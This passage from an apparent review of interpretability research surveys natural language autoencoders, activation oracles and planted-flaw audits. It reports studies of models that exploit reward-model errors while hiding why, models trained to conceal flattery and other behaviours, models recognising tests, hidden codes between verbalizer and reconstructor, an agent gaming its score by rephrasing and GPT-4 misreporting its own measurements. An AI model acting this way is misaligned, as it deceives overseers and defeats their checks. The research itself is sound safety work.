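where h is the original activation, z is the text that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Researchers usually report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

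A plain copy of the subject model has never seen an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each one by listing what a language model would most need in order to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the summaries. This brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

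The next stage trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. It writes several texts for the same activation, and texts with smaller reconstruction errors receive higher rewards. If three texts lead to errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12, training makes texts like the third more likely and texts like the first less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new texts by ordinary regression. The FVE rose to 0.6–0.8.

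The reward does not require the text to be readable. In early runs without the supervised stage, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Starting from summaries avoids this, and a penalty for straying too far from the original style helps keep the text readable. The method also takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains.

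### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is the supervised alternative, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. Training it requires questions with known answers. For example, developers might tell the subject model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, take activations from the conversation that follows, and ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user. The shop's engineer could ask an oracle whether the chatbot expects a refund request, instead of hoping that an NLA's text mentions it.

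However, developers can only train an oracle on things they already know about the activations, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simply rewording the questions raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

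The researchers therefore give more weight to things that an NLA's text mentions without being asked about them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. If they had instead asked an oracle whether the user was Russian, it could have guessed "yes".

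### What each check can show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked the explanations on five tasks where they knew part of the answer in advance. For instance, the explanation should reveal a user's occupation when the conversation makes it clear. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. Opus 4.6's score on a classification task, for example, rose from 83% to 86%. These results show that the explanations contain real information, but not that NLAs are better than other methods, because a language model that read the input would probably do well on all five tasks.

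The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which odd wording carries information that no human reader would notice. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the exact wording evidently carries little hidden information.

But these changes all preserve meaning, so they could miss a code that uses false claims. If "mirror" consistently stood for a lamp, the French translation would presumably work just as well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto detected them by switching to an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's texts. The original reconstructor had depended on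 53–89% of the coded claims, but the independent one depended on only 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Large NLAs may not develop such codes, but switching reconstructors is a stricter test than translation.

Neither test shows whether the described content affects what the subject model does. For that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and used the edits to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

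h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

and α sets the strength. With enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the steering might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem because the edit did not mention any particular number. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and more so than with a random vector. However, the model's preference for even numbers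 depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Anthropic mostly wants to use NLAs to find what a model represents but does not write, above all *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test might behave differently in real use. Nobody can observe this recognition directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker. They explained the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any explanation referred to a test.

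They manipulated awareness in three ways:

- They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the evaluations, including 7 on which the model never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the figure was 26% on a set of coding problems called SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for conversations on Claude's public website.
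- They steered the model towards or away from a state they had derived from prompts that mention testing. The measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

The measure thus moves in the expected direction, but its absolute level is not very informative. A result of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested, and checking 100 tokens instead of 50 could only raise the count. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the NLA found less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in its own writing, partly because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

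A language model graded whether each explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with this grader 97% of the time. This agreement validates the grader but doesn't show that the explanations are true. If an explanation falsely claimed that the model being explained suspected a test, the grader and the researchers would still correctly mark it as mentioning one.

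### Invented details

An NLA's text for the customer's message might mention a late parcel, then add that the courier was DHL and that the customer had written twice before. Anyone can check these claims against the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations of ordinary texts into claims and judge each one. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other specific details. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, the explanation of the passage about a dynasty included a king whom the passage never mentioned.

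Repetition is another useful sign that a claim is true. When the researchers explained the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims generally helped the reconstruction more.

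All of this concerns claims about the input. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about the model's thinking, such as "the model is trying to calm the customer", because there is no text to check them against. Claims about the model's thinking could be wrong more or less often than claims about the input.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved on three open models. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, when a text said that the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The two teams studied different subject models and used different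 judges, which may explain why the other team found a flat rate. Lek and colleagues also count any claim that the text does not state or imply as unsupported, so a correct guess about the text's author would count against the explanation.

These explanations were still useful. Another language model read them without the original text and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. To check that the explanations captured more than the general topic, Lek and colleagues used pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" and asked who lent the book. Before reinforcement learning, the explanation of the right sentence made the correct answer roughly 2–3 times as probable as the explanation of the other sentence did. Within a few hundred training steps, the factor was about 3–11.

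Dingeto's results may explain why so many false details remain. Dingeto took explanations from a released NLA, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and measured the reconstruction again. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a detectable difference, although the explanations as a whole reconstructed the activations well. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases in which a topic was known to be in the activation. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. It seems to depend on the gist of the explanation, so the verbalizer is penalized little for getting a name wrong.

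### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem goes beyond wrong names, because a text can identify an activation without correctly explaining what the model is doing. Suppose the text for the customer's message reads, "complaint about a late parcel; the model is deciding to offer a refund". The part about the parcel may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, the part about the refund adds nothing to the score, and a false account of the model's intentions would score just as well. If the refund part does improve the score, it does so by bringing the reconstructed activation closer to the original, which a false statement can also do.

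They read the deletion results in the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the text rather than truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input, not claims about what the model was doing.

The steering experiments are the best evidence against this objection. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", they changed a claim about how the model viewed its situation, and the model's answers changed to match. So at least some of these claims affect the reconstruction in a way that changes behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the evidence came from steering, not from the reconstruction score. They also offer a weaker reading, in which the model reacts to the edit much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are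 penalised. On that reading, the activation clearly influences the choice, but it might encode a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a leaning towards certain numbers.

The objection therefore shows that reconstruction is not an adequate test of faithfulness, but it doesn't make NLAs useless, because steering can test claims that the reconstruction score can't. Šekrst and Geld propose doing this routinely. A researcher would edit the clause about the model's intentions and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the output doesn't change, the researcher leaves the clause marked as unverified. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two outputs and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. Šekrst and Geld would also list claims that identify the activation separately from claims about its role, and report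 how often the checkable claims are false.

Evaluation awareness is harder to settle. The three manipulations show that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but Šekrst and Geld note that an activation encoding only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. Rewriting a prompt to look more realistic removes those cues, so that experiment can't distinguish evaluation awareness from sensitivity to the cues.

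### Do the explanations go beyond the input text?

The engineer already has the customer's message, so an explanation that only repeats it is of little use even when it is true. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two older methods reveal more than the input text does. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without any training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, much as an oracle does. The questions concerned facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, the same language model got the input text and the question but no activations.

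| Average accuracy | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Reading the activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the recovered text. For Llama, this method did about as well as LIT on most of the six tasks, so LIT may only have been recovering the input text. When the explainer's weights held facts that the subject model's did not, the explainer tended to answer from those facts. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject model, which should reduce this problem, but NLAs need the text-only baseline just as much.

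In one experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author, after removing documents that gave the answer away. Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document itself, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The activations evidently held information that Qwen could not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone, so the clues were in the documents. An NLA can therefore reveal what information a particular model has extracted from a text, even when a stronger model could find the same information by reading it.

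NLAs also work on activations that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the activations of single words, as in king − man + woman. The resulting text named the expected word ("queen" in this example) 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. When they kept only cases in which the third word alone never suggested the expected word, it still appeared in 77–82% of texts. Since "queen" was in none of the inputs, the verbalizer cannot have been copying it.

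### What auditing agents gain

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model for hidden problems. Researchers can test the agent on a model with a planted flaw because they already know what it should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the models that score answers during training. For example, it had learned that these scoring models supposedly favour chocolate in recipes, and it added chocolate while hiding the reason. The agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these errors.

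Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped agents connect the odd habits to a common cause but did not help them find many more habits. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the scoring models. Agents that could search the documents used to plant the flaw often found the answer almost immediately without an NLA.

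*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a small function, "randomNum(max, min)", and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A predicting agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, such as this renaming, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also call an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

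None of the tools helped agents predict which edits would change the behaviour. The researchers measured how often an agent gave a higher probability to an edit that changed the behaviour than to one that did not. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, adding a tool changed this figure by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings, and every interval included zero. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but not the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's texts explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

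Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier because they leave something in the activations that does not belong in the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually a detail of the prompt, which the agent can already see. They also doubt that NLAs are much needed to generate ideas about a single behaviour. Two older Claude models were given only descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, and their first three guesses included the reported cause in at least 60% of attempts. NLAs may still be useful for scanning thousands of conversations for something unusual, which this experiment did not test.

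### Attempts to reduce invented claims

Between July and November 2026, researchers tried changing the training reward, the verbalizer's input and the subject model itself.

Standard training rewards only information that improves a single best guess at the activation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the text says "north or south". This rules out half the possibilities, but north and south cancel out, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward. Lek and colleagues' method, *Flow-NLA*, changes the reward by also giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from north or east, the text rules out east, and the verbalizer gets a reward.

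| Share of claims unsupported or contradicted | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA stayed within one percentage point of standard training on tasks such as identifying a text's topic or language, and it made fewer writing errors. But most claims in its explanations were still unsupported, and the new reward does not check them against the text.

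Bazzani and Mossing added an accuracy check to training. Their verbalizer reads 28 layers instead of one, plus a summary of earlier activations. For the last 50 rounds of training, Claude Opus 4.8 also scores each explanation for accuracy. This scoring made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the accuracy reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. It described an announcement of a Korean language event as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

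Longer training did not always help either. Every score rose in the first 100 rounds, but scores later fell on two tasks, identifying a book's period and naming the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. None of the changes made a difference on another task, in which a judge had to tell from the NLA's text whether a mark pointing to the wrong option had caused Qwen to answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. This fits the results of Karvonen and colleagues, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

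Dingeto's RECAP method trains the subject model. While the model learns to predict text, small add-on predictors must recover chosen facts from its activations, such as whether a certain word has appeared. This forces the model to keep those facts in a form that a *probe*, a linear formula fitted to the activations, can read. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, a new verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly 44–46% of the time, compared with almost never without RECAP.

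The probe is probably the more useful result, because it can check the verbalizer. It ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then had an adversary rewrite explanations to include lies but still reconstruct well, which removed about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have incurred. The RECAP probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while the ordinary probe fell to 51%, about chance. The method covers only facts chosen in advance and requires access to the subject model's training, so an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use it.

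## Letting a language model experiment on another model, with planted flaws as the check

An auditor often cannot see a finished model's activations, but a language model can still explain the model by querying it. The language model guesses a rule from the first outputs, then designs inputs that could prove the guess wrong. The explanation covers the whole model instead of one neuron or activation. Evaluators can check the explanation by planting flaws in the model, as they did to test the auditing agents that read activations.

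### Hiding the answer in advance

A planted-flaw test usually goes like this:

1. The evaluator takes working models and changes some of them in a known way. One copy of the shop's classifier, for example, might now give a much more negative score to every review that mentions a refund. The unchanged copies serve to count false alarms.
2. The evaluator records the changes and the rules for judging reports, and fixes both before the first run.
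3. The explainer gets a tool that returns the model's output for any input. It experiments and writes a report, part of it in a fixed format such as "word: refund; effect: more negative; size: 1.0".
4. A program compares the report with the recorded change.

The idea comes from function-description benchmarks. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, generated more than 2,000 small functions with known rules, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. An agent built on GPT-4 could run each function on inputs of its choice and had to describe it in words or in code. For functions of numbers, its code g counted as correct if the error

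E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

was below 0.1 for inputs between −128 and 128. To score a description in words, another language model had to use it to pick the function's real output from among distractors.

The agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often captured the general rule but missed an exception in a small region. It could also misreport its own results. In one run, the function fell from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 6. GPT-4 measured 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but then wrote that the fall lay between −6 and 0. It also chose inputs poorly, tending to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to spiders. For functions that respond to a concept, giving GPT-4 ten example inputs, two of which fitted the concept, raised its success rate from 56% to 89%, whether or not it then ran its own experiments.

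When a program plants a secret, randomly chosen change in a model, the evaluator knows exactly what the change was and the explainer cannot have memorised it. Published explanations of existing models may be memorised or wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1 on six published *circuits*, groups of components that together carry out a task. Claude's explanations often matched the published ones, and letting it run experiments gave no consistent advantage over a single pass through prepared results. But Claude could recite one circuit from memory, component by component, and could guess parts of others. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous token, but on 150 new texts the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

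### An audit of stroke models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) uses models trained on data from real patients in the International Stroke Trial of the 1990s. The models use 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness, to predict either death within six months or "death or dependency" at six months. The paper trains four kinds of model for each outcome, giving eight clean models. Each model outputs log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability.

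Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each clean model f by adding a flaw δ to its output,

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x).

The flaws were of three types:

- *An underestimated subgroup.* δ is −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. For such a patient, a predicted risk of 50% falls to 27%.
- *A reversed risk factor.* δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient without the risk factor. If drowsiness raises the log-odds by 0.8, δ is −1.6, and drowsiness now lowers them by 0.8.
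- *An implausible step.* δ is +1.0 or −1.0 for everyone above a cut point, such as an age of 69.

The 32 models got random identifiers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each one three times in separate sessions. It could only run calculations and request predictions. Because the flaw was inside the prediction tool, Liu and Yang had to make sure the tool did not reveal it. Before the first run, they noticed that error messages from failed calls would have shown the layer that added the flaw, so they rewrote the messages. Afterwards, a program searched all the calls for attempts to look inside the tool and found none in these runs. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for problems of exactly these three kinds.

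The judging rules excluded vague matches. A reported subgroup counted only if the patients it shared with the planted subgroup made up at least half of all patients in either group, and if the reported shift was −0.5 or lower. A reported step counted only if it had the right input and direction, and its cut point was off by no more than 10% of the input's range.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. The one flaw it missed was the smallest reversal, where the original effect was 0.29. The other reversals had original effects of 0.44 to 1.75.

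Liu and Yang also wrote a script that uses no language model. It searches groups defined by up to three conditions, checks whether any of ten known risk factors lowers the predicted risk, and looks for the largest step in each continuous input. It found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew the types of flaw and gave it the list of risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to devise its own search and supply the medical knowledge. Still, a script is probably the better choice for someone who already knows which kinds of flaw to look for.

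Each report also had to contain a *surrogate*, a simpler formula that imitates the audited model. Liu and Yang measured its faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that the formula reproduces. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates averaged 0.976. An analyst's surrogate, a standard regression fitted to the model's outputs with curves for age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke, averaged 0.959. GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, so some of the advantage presumably comes from the extra terms. A doctor cannot take in 128 terms at a glance, and about 25 of them multiply two inputs together. The study had no human readers, so nobody knows whether doctors would understand the models better with either surrogate, or with the short prose explanation in each report.

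GPT-6 Astra did not need to see inside the models. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) had already compared access to a network's predictions with access to its weights, using simulated networks. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and it did as well with predictions alone as with the weights. When it had the weights but could not run calculations, it was unreliable on all but the smallest networks. A hospital could therefore have a vendor's model audited without the vendor handing over the weights.

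### Long lists of problems

The reports listed much more than the planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra named an average of 10 problems per run on flawed models and 17 on clean ones. A program checked each problem by querying the audited model again. To pass, a subgroup or step had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a supposedly reversed risk factor had to lower the predicted risk on average. Of the 1,089 problems that the program could check, 60% failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%, and they went back to the models to see why:

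| Result of the check | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present in the model, but too small | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the problems in the second row were steps in tree-based models, which build predictions from many small steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to move a predicted risk from 50% to about 54%. GPT-6 Astra described these steps correctly, but few reviewers would care about them. Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results and set no lower limit for "too small", so the 15% is a generous estimate of how often the reports were wrong.

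In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list. But users can't rely on the first item alone, because they don't know in advance whether their model has a serious flaw. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in all but three of its 24 runs on clean models. The program confirmed the top problem in only 6 of these 21 reports, and in 11 it could not find that problem in the model. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every reported problem before a person reads the list. This requires only more queries and no patient data.

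Clean models were also the harder cases in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026). Its small networks decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each network's weights with a written protocol of four rules, without running any code. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but cleared only two of five clean ones without being pushed for an answer. As a baseline, Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude the protocol without the weights. It suspected the same rule every time and predicted the wrong kind of error, so its successes with the weights were not lucky guesses. But simple statistics on the weights, chosen for each type of flaw, found the same flaws in all but one of the 16 networks.

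### True of the model, but not of patients

GPT-6 Astra also had to list relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect, because a model trained on thousands of patients might have learned something about strokes that nobody knew. Liu and Yang tested the relationships from the clean models on patients who had joined the trial after the training period. They counted a relationship as holding if, in a regression that also included all 25 inputs, it had the stated direction and its 95% interval excluded zero.

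| Source of the relationships | Number proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that also held in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% | 12% (2 of 17) |

The regression scan searches the training data directly for strong patterns, without using the models. Its list was shorter because it included only the best candidates, so the fair comparison is in the last column, where the two sources are about equal. They also found mostly the same relationships. Counting each relationship once per outcome, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's held up in the check on the training data, and the scan also found 16 of these. GPT-6 Astra's own estimates of which relationships would hold up were only slightly informative.

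Most of the relationships that failed were probably noise that the models had learned from their training patients and GPT-6 Astra had reported faithfully, rather than errors of explanation. Liu and Yang could see this in the earlier simulations because they had written the formula that generated the data. Networks trained on data without any planted relationship still contained small irregularities, and GPT-6 Astra listed these as "unexpected" and estimated their size correctly. Three networks trained on resamples of the same data even learned the same interaction, which the formula did not contain, so agreement between models is weak evidence too.

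The wording of an explanation should make clear whether it describes the model or the patients. Anyone can check "The model predicts a higher risk for patients who woke up with symptoms" by querying the model, but checking "Patients who wake up with symptoms are at higher risk" requires data on patients.

### What planted flaws cannot show

The flaws in the stroke models were large and artificial, and the only one that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest reversal. The prompt also listed the three kinds of problem. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they did not test what a language model finds when it isn't told what kind of flaw to look for, which is where it would need to outperform a script to be worth using.

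Evaluators can also plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. Nusrat and Nusrat came across another kind by accident. Claude found the planted flaw in their four pilot networks every time, but the networks also had a flaw that nobody had planted. When a request named a body structure that was missing from the patient's file and had no other problem, the networks wrongly sent it to automated planning 24% to 28% of the time. Claude never reported this, but it still had a perfect score on these networks because a planted-flaw test counts only planted flaws.

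The way evaluators plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit it. An auditing agent questioned each version and could make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool uses another model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read activations helped less. The best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on versions that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. It gave almost no advantage on versions that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. A success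 rate measured on flaws planted in one way therefore may not apply to flaws planted in another, and a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than both.

Planting a flaw sometimes fails. *AuditBench* reports that all its main models show their behaviours more than the original model does, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later applied a stricter standard. It required a model to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models it screened passed. If the flaw is absent, an explainer that correctly doesn't report it is still marked wrong. Liu and Yang nearly had this problem, because one of the risk factors they had drawn for reversal had almost no effect in the clean model. They replaced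 it and required an effect of at least 0.25.

### Agents that refine feature descriptions

Language models can also run experiments to improve descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. Nobody knows the correct descriptions of these features, so the agent can judge its own only by their scores.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, start with an ordinary description of a feature, based on the examples that activate it most strongly. Their agent writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not, runs them through the subject model, and scores the description in seven ways, including versions of detection and fuzzing. It then revises the description up to four times to improve the weakest scores. The first description of one feature was "Knowledge and understanding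 expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised versions added that the feature responds to informal French.

A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are weaker evidence for revision than they seem, because the original competed against as many as four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude rates are close to 80%, and the Claude result covers only 60 features. The GPT-4o mini rate is well below 80%, and its original descriptions ranked first more often than those from any single round of revision. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision.

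In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a similar agent that brought no improvement. They first checked 50 descriptions that EleutherAI's software had written for features of a small Gemma model, and found that 19 failed at least one of their criteria:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input, although the feature was really about which word the model would write next.
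- Two were false. One, for example, mentioned "short substrings" when the feature responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words where 14 would do.

They then built an agent that could test hypotheses on new texts and steer the subject model with the feature. On 27 features, its descriptions scored an average of 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for the original software. Human experts' descriptions scored 67.6%, even though Parkhamchuk and Payne considered them better. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and the scoring model used this description to pick out activating texts with 59% accuracy. The software had written only "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. Careful descriptions need qualifications to cover weaker and messier activations, and those qualifications seem to make the descriptions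 harder for the scoring model to apply.

The agent adapted its behavior to the scoring. In one run it stopped experimenting and rephrased its description 45 times to gain 2%. Steering the model could have exposed the seven descriptions that missed a feature's effect on the output, but the agent rarely did this because such discoveries did not raise its score. The study is small and its authors wrote the quality criteria, so their preference for the experts' descriptions needs independent confirmation. Still, it's easy to see how an agent with good tools can end up writing the same descriptions as a system without them.

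Agents can also fail at the experiments themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted the evidence, but then made mistakes in testing them, including incomplete test plans and coding errors. It recommends keeping failed or unfinished experiments visible to the people who review an explanation.

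### Trying out an explanation's advice

Some explanations can be tested without planted flaws, because they tell people what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it also owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a denial. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again and is denied because of the home.

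Arunkumar defines *recourse validity* to capture what is missing. An explanation has it if changing only the facts it cites, while still asking for the same thing, can turn the denial into an approval. Let R₁, …, Rₖ be the smallest sets of changeable facts that each suffice for a denial, and let Δ be the changeable facts that the explanation cites. Then the explanation is valid exactly when

Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

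so it has to cite at least one fact from each set. In the example, R₁ is {assets} and R₂ is {home}. An explanation that cites only the assets misses R₂.

Twenty language models explained denials under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, student aid and access to software. When a denial had several reasons, the models gave valid explanations between 23% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. The strongest models reached at least 92%, but most of them did clearly worse when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the share of valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models with room to improve.

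Checking whether the cited reasons were correct did almost nothing to identify the explanations that would fail. The check scored 0.49 at separating valid from invalid explanations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Arunkumar used GPT-6 Luna as a judge, it scored 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were true and 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Anyone who uses a language model to judge this kind of explanation should therefore ask it about the outcome.

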